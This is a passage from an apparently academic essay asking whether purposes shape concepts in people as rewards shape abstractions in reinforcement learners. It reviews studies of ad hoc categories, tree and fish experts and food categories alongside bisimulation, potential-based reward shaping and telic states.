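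The first experiment, with 140 students, is probably the one that Chrysikou (2005) had described at a conference in *Goal-Derived Categorization as Predictor of Problem-Solving Performance*. The students were randomly assigned to four groups of 35. Two groups practised putting objects into their usual taxonomic categories and also into goal-derived ones, for example by thinking of a shoe as a possible hammer. For one of these groups, the practice included "critical" items, presumably objects that would appear in the problems. The other two groups did unrelated exercises (a word-association task and a test of finding simple shapes inside complex figures). Everyone then attempted seven problems that tend to require a sudden insight, including the candle problem.

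The students who had practised forming categories solved more of the problems. The benefit remained after Chrysikou adjusted for gender and for scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. Training, gender and SAT scores together accounted for 29% of the variation in performance. In the second 2006 experiment, with 80 people, practice helped even though nobody had told the participants that it was relevant to the problems, so they probably did not improve just because they took the exercise as a hint.

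These results show that the practice helped, but not that it worked by changing how people categorized the objects in the problems. *Improving insight and non-insight problem solving with brief interventions* (2012) compared a similar exercise, in which people think of alternative uses for common objects, with self-affirmation, in which people reflect on values important to them. Both improved performance on insight problems and visual reasoning problems. The study attributes the benefits to better executive functioning, the general ability to control one's thoughts and actions in pursuit of a goal. Self-affirmation gives people no practice in regrouping objects, so such practice is not necessary for the improvement.

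Another possibility is that the exercise gets people used to producing many different ideas. MacGregor, Cunningham and Walinga (2020), in *An Experimental Comparison of Approaches to Training Insight*, reviewed earlier experiments and found some evidence that both this kind of training and training in restructuring a problem work, but no study that had compared the two. Chrysikou's word-association group had also practised coming up with responses, so producing words is probably not enough by itself, but word association doesn't require people to look for new uses. A more direct test would be to ask people partway through the candle problem what the box could be used for. If Chrysikou is right, those who had done the exercise should be more likely to mention a support for the candle, and those who mention it should be the ones who go on to solve the problem.

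## How far do purposes shape a person's lasting concepts?

Someone who thinks of a tack box as a possible candle holder is still using concepts they already had, such as box, wall and candle. Goals may only rearrange these concepts for a few minutes, or they may help determine, over years, which concepts a person has. Which of these is true matters for premise 3 of the argument from human planning, that people understand one another's representations. If people have much the same concepts whatever they are trying to do, they can use those shared concepts to make sense of one another's temporary groupings.

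### The case for a shared stock

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that the most common everyday categories, such as birds and fish, follow correlational structure, meaning that they group things by features that tend to occur together (Medin and Rips, *Concepts and Categories*). If so, people should find it easy to tell birds from fish whether they want to eat them or draw them.

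Rosch and colleagues asked people to list the features of broader and narrower categories. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) reports that people listed an average of 3 shared features for furniture, 9 for categories such as tables, and 10.3 for categories such as kitchen tables. Going from furniture to tables therefore adds much more information than going from tables to kitchen tables. Rosch and colleagues called the level of tables and chairs the *basic level*. Adults prefer to name objects at this level, children learn its names first, and people categorize objects fastest at it.

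Living things are a better test than furniture of whether clusters exist regardless of purpose, because people build furniture for a purpose, such as tables to put things on. Coley and colleagues compared students at Northwestern University with the Itzaj Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of Guatemala. They asked both groups how far a new fact about one kind of plant or animal would extend, such as how likely it is that all fish have a certain enzyme if all trout have it. Both groups readily extended facts to a whole kind such as trout or oak, but were much less willing to extend them to all fish or all trees. So people with very different ways of life agreed on which clusters are strongest.

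They may have had different reasons, though. In Rosch's experiments, American students had treated fish and trees, rather than trout and oaks, as the basic level. Coley and colleagues suspect that the Northwestern students were relying on language. Even someone who couldn't recognize an oak could infer from a name such as "red oak" that oaks belong together. If so, people can learn a category from other speakers without sharing the experience or purpose that made it useful to those speakers.

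Which clusters a person notices also seems to depend on learning, though the clusters themselves may be there for anyone to find. Medin, Lynch and Solomon (2000), in *Are There Kinds of Concepts?*, review evidence that experts may prefer more specific names than novices do, and can confirm that a specific name fits an object as quickly as a general one.

Barsalou's *Context-independent and context-dependent information in concepts* (1982) suggests how a concept can be both stable and sensitive to goals. It distinguishes *context-independent properties*, which come to mind whenever someone encounters the word, from *context-dependent properties*, which come to mind only in situations that make them relevant. Medin and colleagues give the example of a basketball. People think of it as round in any context, but they may think of its ability to float only when they need something buoyant.

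On this account, context-independent properties form the core meaning of a word, and a goal affects which other properties a person retrieves. Two people with different goals can therefore both know what a basketball is. If one suggests using it as a float, the other will probably understand at once, even if they had never thought of that use before. But the distinction doesn't explain why some properties belong to the core. A property that someone needs every day might become part of the core, and then an old goal would affect what the person thinks of even when they are pursuing a new one.

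### Categories that become permanent

Repeated goals can certainly add to a person's lasting categories. Barsalou's most striking example is food. Apples, salmon and bread belong to different natural clusters, but people group them together because they eat them. The category is so familiar that it hardly seems to serve a goal. Barsalou gives a similar account of "merchandise", "buyer", "seller" and "payment", which name the roles that people and things play in a purchase. Someone who has never sold anything still learns what merchandise is, so a name can spread a category beyond the people who first needed it.

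De Benedetto (2024), in *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, extends this idea to science, arguing that several scientific concepts are goal-derived because scientists construct and use them to suit the context and their purposes. Philosophers have usually assumed that concepts such as force and gene work like the concepts of dog and tree, with a stable content that represents some kind of thing. De Benedetto's argument relies on philosophers' accounts of scientific practice, so it is less direct evidence than an experiment on how scientists think. But if the argument is right, some of people's most durable and abstract concepts grew out of particular purposes.

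Goals may also change categories that do follow natural clusters. Barsalou's *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* showed that closeness to an ideal predicts typicality in taxonomic categories as well as goal-derived ones. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) describe a clear example from the anthropologist Scott Atran's work with pictures of 104 Central American birds. For both the Itzaj and University of Michigan students, small perching birds such as sparrows had a high average similarity to other birds. The students also considered these the "true" birds, but the Itzaj chose the wild turkey because it is beautiful and its meat is tasty.

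The two groups therefore saw similar resemblances among birds but disagreed about which birds best represented the category. The Itzaj eat turkeys, so a purpose may explain their choice, but they also differ from Michigan students in language, culture and knowledge of birds. A better comparison would be between people who live in the same place and know the same things well, but use them differently.

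### Trees to study, plant or prune

Medin's research group found such people among tree professionals in the Chicago area. The taxonomists worked mainly in research and education. The landscapers chose trees to suit a particular setting, and the park maintenance workers planted and pruned trees, treated diseased ones and removed dead ones.

In a 1997 study that Lynch and colleagues summarize, Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran gave 24 of these experts cards naming 48 local trees. The experts grouped the trees that "go together by nature", combined their groups into larger ones, divided them into smaller ones, and explained their choices.

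The experts showed a clear consensus in how they sorted the trees, and most groups followed botanical relationships or the form of the trees, whatever the expert's job. The taxonomists' sorting correlated at 0.97 with the scientific classification, and they formed no groups based on a practical goal. Landscapers formed the most goal-based groups, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main practical group was "weed trees", which tend to grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep.

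Landscapers had also sorted trees by their uses, but they relied on scientifically relevant relationships when they reasoned about unfamiliar properties of trees. They could therefore set aside a practical grouping when the question called for botany. Maintenance workers used the same organization for both sorting and reasoning.

Lynch and colleagues asked 24 experts from the same project (5 taxonomists, 9 landscapers and 10 maintenance workers) and 20 Northwestern students to rate each of the 48 species on how good an example of a tree it was. They tested whether the ratings depended on a species' average similarity to other trees, its height, its weediness, how common it was and how familiar it was to the raters. They measured weediness by counting how many experts had put the species in a group of weed trees in the sorting task.

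The students' ratings depended almost entirely on familiarity. Few of them had heard of their favourite, the Amur maple, but presumably they trusted the word "maple". The experts ranked the tree 46th, and it is one of the shortest on the list.

Experts rated tall trees that were not weedy as better examples of trees. With the other factors held constant, their ratings correlated at 0.54 with height and −0.59 with weediness. The correlation with average similarity was weaker, at 0.35. All the factors together explained 69% of the variation in the ratings, and leaving out similarity reduced this only to 65%. So the best examples were not average trees, even though the category follows a natural cluster.

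The weediness result fits the idea that goals shape lasting concepts. A weedy tree drops branches, clogs gutters or sprouts where nobody wants it, and these are faults only because of what people want from trees. Height is harder to explain this way. Lynch and colleagues considered whether tall trees might be valuable for their shade, but the experts rarely mentioned shade. Lynch and colleagues suggest that height helps to distinguish trees from shrubs and other plants. If so, an ideal can come from the contrast between neighbouring categories, and evidence that people judge by ideals does not always show that they judge by goals.

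The three groups also gave similar typicality ratings despite their different jobs, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.81 between the groups' average ratings. Taxonomists rated weedy trees as poor examples even though they had not used weediness to sort them and their job did not include keeping streets tidy. They may have picked up this attitude from other professionals, or from living among the same trees.

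Coley and colleagues found a much larger difference when they asked about disease. For example, they told experts that one new disease affects the eastern white pine and the weeping willow and another affects two species of birch, then asked which was likely to affect more other kinds of tree. Someone who relies on botanical classification will probably choose the first disease, because a disease that can infect both a pine and a willow can presumably infect many trees in between.

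| | Taxonomists | Landscapers | Maintenance workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical groups when sorting | None | Most of the three | Mainly weed trees |
| Correlation of typicality with height | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Correlation of typicality with weediness | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Chose the disease of the more varied pair | 86% | 71% | 27% |

Maintenance workers usually chose the disease of the more similar pair. They often explained that birches are very susceptible to disease and widely planted, so a disease of birches would have more chances to spread. This is sensible, and Coley and colleagues stress that the question has no obviously correct answer. Some taxonomists and many landscapers also gave such ecological reasons for at least some of their answers.

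The experts' reasoning could therefore differ more than their sorting, depending on the question. But their jobs may not fully explain the difference. Taxonomists and landscapers generally had more formal education than maintenance workers, and the experts were not randomly assigned to their professions. When Coley and colleagues gave the Itzaj similar problems about mammals, they tended to choose the less varied pair, as the maintenance workers had, and gave ecological reasons. They chose the more varied pair only 35% of the time. Since the Itzaj do not share the maintenance workers' job, practical knowledge of how living things affect one another may matter more than any particular goal.

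### Two ways to classify the same dinner

Landscapers could switch between botanical and practical groups, and most people do something similar with food. In the seven studies in *Food for thought*, Ross and Murphy (1999) asked people to come up with categories of food, rate how well foods fitted categories, sort foods into groups and draw inferences about them.

As Medin and colleagues explain, these studies compared taxonomic categories, such as breads, meats and fruits, with *script categories*, such as snacks and dinner foods, which depend on when or how people eat something. A food can belong to both kinds of category, as a bagel is both a bread and a breakfast food (Murphy and Ross, 1999, *Induction with cross-classified categories*).

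Script categories were less accessible than taxonomic ones, but people used both to draw inferences, and which they used depended on the kind of inference. For example, if steak is high in iron, it makes sense to expect the same of other meats, but if people often drink wine with steak, it makes more sense to expect them to drink it with other dinner foods. A person planning family meals may need both kinds of inference within a few minutes.

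The tree studies compare people with different jobs, but the food research suggests that one person can keep both a classification that serves everyday goals and one based on the foods' own features. People may therefore share the same concepts, including several ways of classifying the same things, and still disagree about which classification to use.

### Knowing something without thinking of it

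Two people may group things differently because they know different things, or because different parts of the same knowledge come to mind. In *Ethnography and Experiments*, the anthropologist Norbert Ross (not the Ross of the food studies) and Medin designed a series of tasks to separate these possibilities. They compared Menominee (Native American) fishing experts in central Wisconsin with experts from the surrounding majority culture. The two groups had similar expertise and a median of 40 years' experience. Menominee experts put more emphasis on fishing for food, while majority-culture experts put more on fishing for sport, especially for large and prestigious fish.

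Fifteen people from each group sorted 44 local species. Their sortings agreed strongly overall, and both groups' sortings reflected the size and desirability of the fish, but the Menominee experts' also reflected habitat. Ross and Medin then took the experts quickly through 210 pairs of fish, asking whether either species affected the other. Of the relationships that at least 70% of either group reported, 85% were reported by both groups, 14% by only the Menominee experts, and 1% by only the majority-culture experts. The majority-culture experts had mainly considered adult fish, whereas the Menominee experts also considered how a species might, for example, eat another's young.

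The majority-culture experts seem to have known as much as the Menominee experts about young fish and habitats. When Ross and Medin asked both groups to put together fish that live in the same places, they found no reliable difference. One to two years after the original interviews, they asked about 34 of the pairs again, at a slower pace. Majority-culture experts now reported an average of 29.3 relationships, compared with 17.0 for the same pairs before, while the Menominee experts' answers showed no reliable change. The majority-culture experts might have learned something in the meantime, but they more likely knew about most of these relationships all along and needed time to think of them.

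This is good evidence that people can organize similar knowledge differently, but weaker evidence that their purposes cause the difference. Both groups fish for largely the same species with the same methods, so Ross and Medin attribute the result mainly to culture, which they think gives people different "habits of the mind". Still, they suggest that the majority-culture experts organized their knowledge around the goal of catching adult fish.

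In another study, Ross and Medin found a closer connection with everyday work. They asked 130 adults in Zinacantán, a Maya community in southern Mexico, to name all the trees they could. Women named 9.7 on average and men 8.5. The gap came largely from a few species that women use in their work, often as firewood. Many of the men had left farming for jobs such as driving taxis, and older men tended to name slightly more trees than younger ones. But because people had to come up with the names themselves, we can't tell whether the men had never learned the missing names or didn't think of them.

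The fish study helps explain how someone could understand a person who organizes the same subject differently. A majority-culture expert may need only a reminder to understand that one fish eats another's young, but a reminder would not help someone who had never learned about young fish, or about fish at all.

### Are all concepts ad hoc?

Some researchers go further and argue that people have no fixed concepts that a goal could rearrange. Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan defend this view in their 2015 chapter *All concepts are ad hoc concepts*, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett takes a similar position. They argue that each representation of a category adapts to the situation, so a person never represents the category in exactly the same way twice, whether it is dogs, birds or things to save from a fire.

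*Concepts and goals*, a page of notes to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, gives the example of an apple. Someone who wants to eat it may think of features relevant to eating, someone who wants to plant a tree may think of the seeds, and someone choosing a present may think that apples look nice in a gift basket. If a concept is only what comes to mind on a given occasion, these people have different concepts of an apple.

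This view conflicts with Barsalou's 1982 proposal that certain properties come to mind every time. But Barsalou later came to doubt that concepts are stable. In 1987 he argued that people's typicality judgements change with context, and that even one person's judgements vary from one occasion to another. He called stable concepts in long-term memory an "analytic fiction". His objection to calling all concepts ad hoc therefore does not rest on most of them staying the same.

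Barsalou objects that the phrase treats two phenomena as one. People represent any category differently on different occasions, and they sometimes group things for a goal even though those things belong to different natural clusters. The first can happen without the second. A person who wants a pet and a person who fears being bitten may think of different features of dogs but still agree about which animals are dogs. The second can also happen without much of the first, as when a regular camper always packs the same dissimilar things.

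Barsalou's distinction helps in judging how much purposes change a person's concepts. The apple example shows that a goal can change which features a person thinks of, but not which things count as apples. Evidence for new groupings has to come from cases such as food categories or "weed trees", and even in these cases people seem to keep their older categories. The landscapers grouped trees by their uses but could still reason about them botanically, and people who think of steak as a dinner food also know that it is meat.

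If Casasanto, Lupyan and Barrett are right, however, premise 3 needs a different explanation. There would be no fixed concepts for people to share, but they could still understand one another by drawing on similar long-term knowledge to build similar concepts when they learn what someone is trying to do. For example, a person planning to eat an apple already knows about the seeds and can easily think of them when somebody mentions planting a tree.

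## Is it reward or purpose that shapes a representation?

People who plan to eat an apple or plant a tree have a purpose but receive no numerical reward for what they do, whereas a reinforcement learner does. The argument from human planning treats a person's goal and a machine's reward as equivalent because both determine what a representation leaves out. But a designer can express one purpose through many reward functions. If two of these produce different abstractions, a machine's abstractions depend on the reward itself as well as the purpose behind it, and the comparison with people is less exact than the argument assumes.

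### Situations that earn the same rewards

Researchers call the strictest kind of reward-relative abstraction *bisimulation*. It sorts states into groups. According to the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states $s$ and $s'$ can share a group only if every action $a$ meets two conditions:

$$r(s,a) = r(s',a),$$

$$P(C \mid s, a) = P(C \mid s', a) \ \text{ whichever group } C \text{ is.}$$

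Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(C \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching group $C$, the sum of the probabilities of reaching each of its members. Every action must give the same reward in both states and have the same chance of leading to each group, but it can lead to different members of that group.

Suppose a program has to get out of a building. It starts in a hall with doors to two rooms, A and B. From either room it can leave by an exit, which earns a reward of 1, or go back to the hall, which earns 0. A might be a kitchen and B a library, but the same actions earn the same rewards and lead to the same places, so the program can group the two rooms together. It needs only three groups: the hall, the rooms and the outside.

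Putting every state in its own group would also satisfy the definition, so researchers usually look for the grouping with the fewest groups. *DeepMDP* (2019) points out that any given action has the same optimal value in all the states of a group. A program can therefore act optimally without telling those states apart.

But bisimulation also preserves distinctions that a program doesn't need in order to act well. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) explains that bisimulation's conditions apply to all actions, even ones with bad outcomes. If room A had a trapdoor that took 5 points from the program and room B had one that took 10, bisimulation would no longer merge the rooms, although the program should avoid both trapdoors. Premise 1, that machines keep only the distinctions that reward requires, can therefore mean two things. A program might keep what it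 needs to predict the reward for anything it could do, or only what it needs to earn as much as possible.

A construal, by contrast, keeps every square of a maze separate but can leave out obstacles. Bisimulation can merge squares, but it has to account for every reachable obstacle, including those people ignore because they don't affect the best route, since each one changes what happens when somebody steers into it.

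### A bonus that separates the rooms

Designers often add extra rewards along the way to help a program learn, which they call *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a safe way to do this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

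$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 by which the program multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which plans are best. Without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of bonus will leave the best plans unchanged.

Now suppose the designer gives room A a potential of 1 and everywhere else a potential of 0.

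| Move | Original reward | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to A | 0 | $\gamma$ |
| Hall to B | 0 | 0 |
| A to the exit | 1 | 0 |
| B to the exit | 1 | 1 |
| A back to the hall | 0 | −1 |
| B back to the hall | 0 | 0 |

A program that goes through room A earns $\gamma$ immediately and then 0. One that goes through room B earns 0 and then 1, which is worth $\gamma$ because it comes later. Both routes are still worth $\gamma$, as they were before the designer added the bonus, and the best action in each room is also the same. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) derives the general rule that the bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential. In room A, the value of leaving by the exit falls from 1 to 0 and the value of going back falls from $\gamma^2$ to $\gamma^2 - 1$, so leaving is still better.

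The purpose is the same, but the abstraction is different because taking the exit now earns a reward of 0 from room A and 1 from room B. The program can no longer merge the two rooms, so it needs four groups instead of three.

The penalty for leaving room A preserves the purpose. A program that enters the room and comes straight back earns $\gamma$ and then −1 a step later, which cancel out after discounting. If the designer gave a reward of $\gamma$ for entering and no penalty for leaving, the program could earn more by never reaching the exit. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, going through room A to the exit would earn 1.8, while walking in and out of the room forever would earn about 4.7.

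Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. Two reward functions can also differ in form but express the same preferences about how to act. In one of their examples, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours sets an intermediate goal of improving on the previous day's time. The runner also has to count getting slower as a loss, because otherwise the best plan would be to slow down and improve repeatedly. In Abel and Ho's terms, shaping with a potential changes a goal's form but not its meaning, and the two-room example shows that bisimulation depends on the form.

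*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) makes this dependence look rather arbitrary. It proves that a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives only the original rewards but starts with higher estimates for states with a high potential. For many ways of choosing actions, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. In the building, the second learner would start by estimating that any action in room A is worth 1. Yet the rooms merge only under the second learner's rewards.

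Value-guided construal doesn't have this problem. The bonuses and penalties along any plan add up to the same total, which depends only on where the plan starts. This is true in the simplified task as well as in the real one, because the cancelling does not depend on where actions lead. So if a planner can attach utilities to moves as well as places, the bonus changes the value of all construals by the same amount and the best one stays the best. Two other changes to the reward show how differently the two kinds of simplification behave:

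| Change to the reward | Purpose | Bisimulation groups | Best construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a bonus based on a potential | Same | Can change | Same |
| Multiply every reward by five | Same | Same | Can include more details |
| Reverse the sign of every reward | Opposite | Same | Can change |

The second row shows that higher stakes can give programs with the same purpose different abstractions, as with the cyclist who is or isn't in a hurry. Programs with opposite purposes can also have the same abstraction. In the third row, taking the exit reduces the reward by 1 from either room, so a program that has to stay in the building merges the rooms just as one that has to get out does.

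This is a problem for step 5 of the argument, which attributes foreignness to a difference in purpose. Someone who knew only that the program was trying to get out could look inside it, find that it distinguished room A from room B, and not understand why. They would also need to know about the bonus in its reward. That takes only a sentence to explain, so the abstraction is foreign in the mildest sense at most.

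How much this matters in practice depends on what a program learns to predict. MuZero is trained to predict reward, so with the bonus its hidden states would have to distinguish the two rooms. A program that only had to store the best action in each state could still treat them as the same. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes five kinds of abstraction that differ in what they preserve, from bisimulation to one that preserves only the best plan. The size of the bonus can matter too. With a potential of 0.01 for room A, strict bisimulation would still separate the rooms, but *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) measures the distance between states, and by that measure the rooms would be almost the same.

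### Starting from the goal

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose a kind of abstraction that depends on the purpose by definition. They start with *experiences*, which are sequences of observations and actions, such as everything a rat sees and does on one run through a maze. The rat's way of behaving, together with the layout of the maze, gives each possible experience a probability. A goal $g$ is then a preference ordering over these probability distributions. If the goal ranks two distributions $A$ and $B$ as equally good, Amir and colleagues write $A \sim_g B$. A *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a set of distributions that the goal treats as equal. The complete set of telic states is

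$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H})/\!\sim_g,$$

where $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ stands for all distributions over experiences and the slash means dividing them into groups of equals.

Amir and colleagues illustrate this with someone choosing a walking route to a park. If the walker only wants to get there, the six possible routes are equally good and form a single telic state. If the walker also wants a coffee on the way, the same routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't. They trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of around the seventh century, who argued that people group different objects as cups because they can drink from all of them. This is close to Barsalou's account of ad hoc categories.

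A bonus like the one for room A would not affect telic states, because it doesn't change the preferences. But telic states explain less than construals do. They group whole ways of behaving, so they don't determine which street corners the walker should keep in mind. They also need a ready-made list of possible observations and actions, much as a construal needs a list of obstacles. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, an earlier version of the theory, acknowledge that this leaves perception and movement to be explained instead of states.

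Nobody can detect tiny differences in probability, so Amir and colleagues count two distributions as equal under a goal if their chances of success differ by no more than a small amount. If that amount is 0.05, a 50% chance counts as equal to a 54% chance, and 54% as equal to 58%, but 50% does not count as equal to 58%. The groups then overlap, so the definition no longer divides experiences into separate states.

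### Can reward express every goal?

One motivation for telic states is doubt that a reward function can capture every goal. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 theorem about *Markov* reward functions, which depend only on the current state and not on what happened before. By this theorem, every finite environment has some set of acceptable plans that no such function can separate from the unacceptable ones.

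For example, suppose a guard passes two lamps every night and sets each one to red or green. The guard wants the colours to match, but the state records only which lamp the guard has reached. No reward function can express this goal. Red followed by red must be worth more than red followed by green, so red must earn more than green at the second lamp. But green followed by green must also be worth more than green followed by red, so green must earn more than red at the same lamp.

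The obvious reply is to have the state also record the colour of the first lamp, so that the designer can give a reward of 1 at the second lamp for a match. Amir and colleagues object that this can produce an unmanageable number of states. They imagine a rat that gets food only after it has visited several places in order, each within a certain time. If the state records whether the rat has visited each of ten places, there are 1,024 combinations even without the timing. They predict that a learner based on telic states would master such tasks faster, but they have not tested this.

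Their other objection is that a reward function may not explain why people value an activity. Musicians may enjoy the patterns in the piece they are playing, and basketball players may enjoy how their movements fit with their teammates'. Amir and colleagues allow that a sufficiently tailored reward function might express such goals, but they think it would still leave out what makes the activities worth doing.

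So the disagreement is partly about what counts as reward. If a reward function can depend on everything that has happened so far, it can express far more goals, and the two sides nearly agree. Abel and Ho report that Bowling and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent when an agent's only information is its stream of observations. The preferences must satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth that concerns time. The two approaches are also close in the 2023 version of the telic theory, which was used to infer rats' goals from their choices between two wells of sugar water, using a weighted count of large servings, short delays and turns to the right. The rats, unsurprisingly, favoured large servings and short delays. Such a weighted count is effectively a reward function.

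The argument about machines does not depend on who is right about this. Even if every purpose can be expressed as a reward function, most can be expressed by many different ones, and the two-room example needs only two reward functions that express the same purpose.

### Choosing the worst instead of the best

In most experiments on choice, participants pick the option they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits their goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated reward from fit with the goal. In each of two studies, 30 people rated how much they would like to have various consumer goods and then saw the goods in sets of four. They had to choose the best item in half of the sets and the worst item in the other half.

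Frömer and colleagues found that as the average value of a set of options rose, people got faster at choosing the best item (slopes of −0.33 and −0.39 in the two studies) and slower at choosing the worst (0.42 and 0.38). Once the analysis accounted for how well the options fitted the current goal, their overall reward value had no reliable effect on speed. The result was the same in a follow-up study in which participants received one of the products depending on their choices, and in another in which they chose only the worst item. Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are good, and researchers had assumed that the prospect of reward speeds people up. If so, people should also have chosen the worst item faster when the options were better.

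This resembles the reversal of sign in the two-room example. Someone who has ranked the items from best to worst could use the ranking for either task by reading it from one end or the other. Frömer and colleagues scanned the participants in the second study and looked at brain regions that usually respond to value. Activity in these regions depended on how much better the chosen item suited the current goal than the others did, not on how much more rewarding it was. But activity also rose with the overall reward value of the set under both instructions, as did people's ratings of how much they liked the set. People therefore seem to register reward even when it is irrelevant to their goal.

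"Reward" in this experiment means how much a person would like to have something, not the number used to train a machine. A designer who wanted a program to find the worst item would reward it for finding it. Frömer and colleagues' results show that people's choices depend on more than what they find pleasant, but the results don't separate a purpose from the kind of reward a reinforcement learner receives.

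Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, came closer by keeping the outcome the same. They asked 31 people who had not eaten for four hours to bid for snacks, and then showed them pairs. In some blocks participants indicated the snack they would prefer to eat, and in others the one they would prefer not to eat. Participants knew from the start that the researchers would draw one pair at random at the end, and that they could buy the snack they had preferred, whichever question they had answered. Both questions therefore had the same purpose, getting the better snack, and only the meaning of the response differed.

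In a study by Sepulveda and colleagues, people looked longer at the better snack when they had to pick the one they wanted, and at the worse snack when they had to pick the one to avoid. This pattern remained when the researchers left out the last two looks before each choice, so it didn't arise only because people look at an item as they select it. When choosing what to eat, people were also more confident if both snacks were good, and when choosing what to avoid, they were more confident if both were bad. Another 32 people showed the same reversals when they had to pick the circle with the most or the fewest dots, a task that has little to do with pleasure.

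Sepulveda and colleagues suggest that this is a habit carried over from choices with more options. Someone choosing the best of five snacks should find out more about the top two, because only that information is likely to change the choice. Someone choosing one to discard should find out more about the bottom two for the same reason. With only two snacks, the top two and the bottom two are the same pair, so looking more at one snack than the other doesn't help.

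This is a human counterpart to the bonus for room A, since changing how the task is set up affects what people attend to even though the purpose stays the same. The immediate aim does change, from finding a good snack to finding a bad one, but the outcome does not. Abel and Ho similarly suggest that cooking at home more may be an easier goal to plan with than eating out less, though the two are nearly the same, because a person can start by thinking of one dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid. It is therefore too simple to say that people respond to purposes while machines respond to the form of their reward.

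Purposes also affect which rewards people continue to notice. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* reports that 30 people became less sensitive to the value of alternatives as they progressed toward a goal. Activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain that responds to reward, stopped reflecting the value of the alternatives but still reflected the value of the current goal.

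The desert-island experiment by Castegnetti and colleagues suggests how purpose and reward may fit together in people. An item's price did not predict whether participants would choose it to light a fire or anchor a boat. The researchers also trained a program to tell from brain activity whether an item was useful for one goal, then tested it on the other. Using activity in one prefrontal region, the program was right 52.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it did no better on the goal it was trained on (51.8%). These figures are above chance by more than luck would explain, but only just, so they are weak evidence. If the finding holds up, the brain works out how useful something is for the current purpose and then represents the answer in the same way for different purposes. That representation would work much like an internal reward that changes with the person's purpose.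 A program with one fixed reward function does not work out usefulness for each purpose in this way, because its designer has already turned the purpose into numbers.

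## Can people understand a representation built for a purpose they do not share?

People routinely understand one another's simplifications, but they usually know roughly what the other person is trying to do. Premise 3, that people understand one another's representations, has so far rested mostly on this everyday experience. In the last experiment of *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou ran a stricter test: he showed people the members of a category without telling them its purpose, to see whether they could still tell what the members had in common.

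### Naming a category with and without its story

In Experiment 4, 24 students saw 14 sets of four items and tried to name a category that all four belonged to. Eight sets came from ad hoc categories, three from common ones (fruit, birds and sports), and three were unrelated words, such as "blue", "erase", "riddle" and "monkey". Half of the students read a short story about someone with a goal before each set. For the unrelated words, the story had nothing to do with the items.

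One ad hoc set consisted of moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico, and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Anyone who has just read about Roy and the Mafia will see these as ways for Roy to avoid being killed. Without that context, they could be read as one person's daydreams.

| | Ad hoc | Common | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets labelled, with story | 97% | 100% | 14% |
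| Sets labelled, without story | 83% | 100% | 31% |
| Ease of finding a label (1 to 7), with story | 6.33 | 6.83 | 1.31 |
| Ease of finding a label, without story | 4.29 | 6.94 | 1.97 |
| Fit of the label (1 to 7), with story | 6.08 | 6.72 | 1.31 |
| Fit of the label, without story | 3.43 | 6.83 | 1.89 |
| Agreement between students' labels (0 to 1), with story | 0.90 | 0.89 | – |
| Agreement between students' labels, without story | 0.59 | 0.98 | – |

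The percentages of ad hoc sets labelled understate how much the story mattered. Students without a story still labelled 83% of these sets, but they didn't think their labels fitted well, and they disagreed with one another. When six judges sorted the labels by meaning, twelve labels for the same ad hoc set expressed almost six categories if the students had no story, and only slightly more than two if they had one.

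Students with a story labelled the unrelated words less often than students without one (about 5 labels compared with 11). This suggests that a story doesn't simply make people readier to see a pattern in anything, but the numbers are small.

Some of the stories also nearly stated the category. In one, Martin has trouble making friends and decides to do something about it, and the category is ways to make friends. A student could get that label from the story alone. But the students also had to judge whether the label fit getting involved in local politics, getting rich, having a garage sale and going to school, and their high ratings suggest that they could see how these might be ways to make friends.

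The students presumably weren't hiding from the Mafia as Roy was, but they only had to imagine his purpose to understand the category. Ad hoc categories are therefore alien in the mildest sense, because they are unfamiliar only until somebody names the purpose. The same is probably true of the "weed trees" of Chicago's maintenance workers, which make sense to anyone who hears about the blocked gutters.

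This is a problem for the claim in step 5 that a difference in purpose would make an abstraction alien. Neither group of students shared Roy's purpose, but only the group that didn't know it struggled. Barsalou adds that it may be best for people not to notice such categories unprompted. People wouldn't want to think of "emergency firewood" and "fits in the trunk of a car" every time they saw a chair, so someone who fails to recognize a category may need only a cue.

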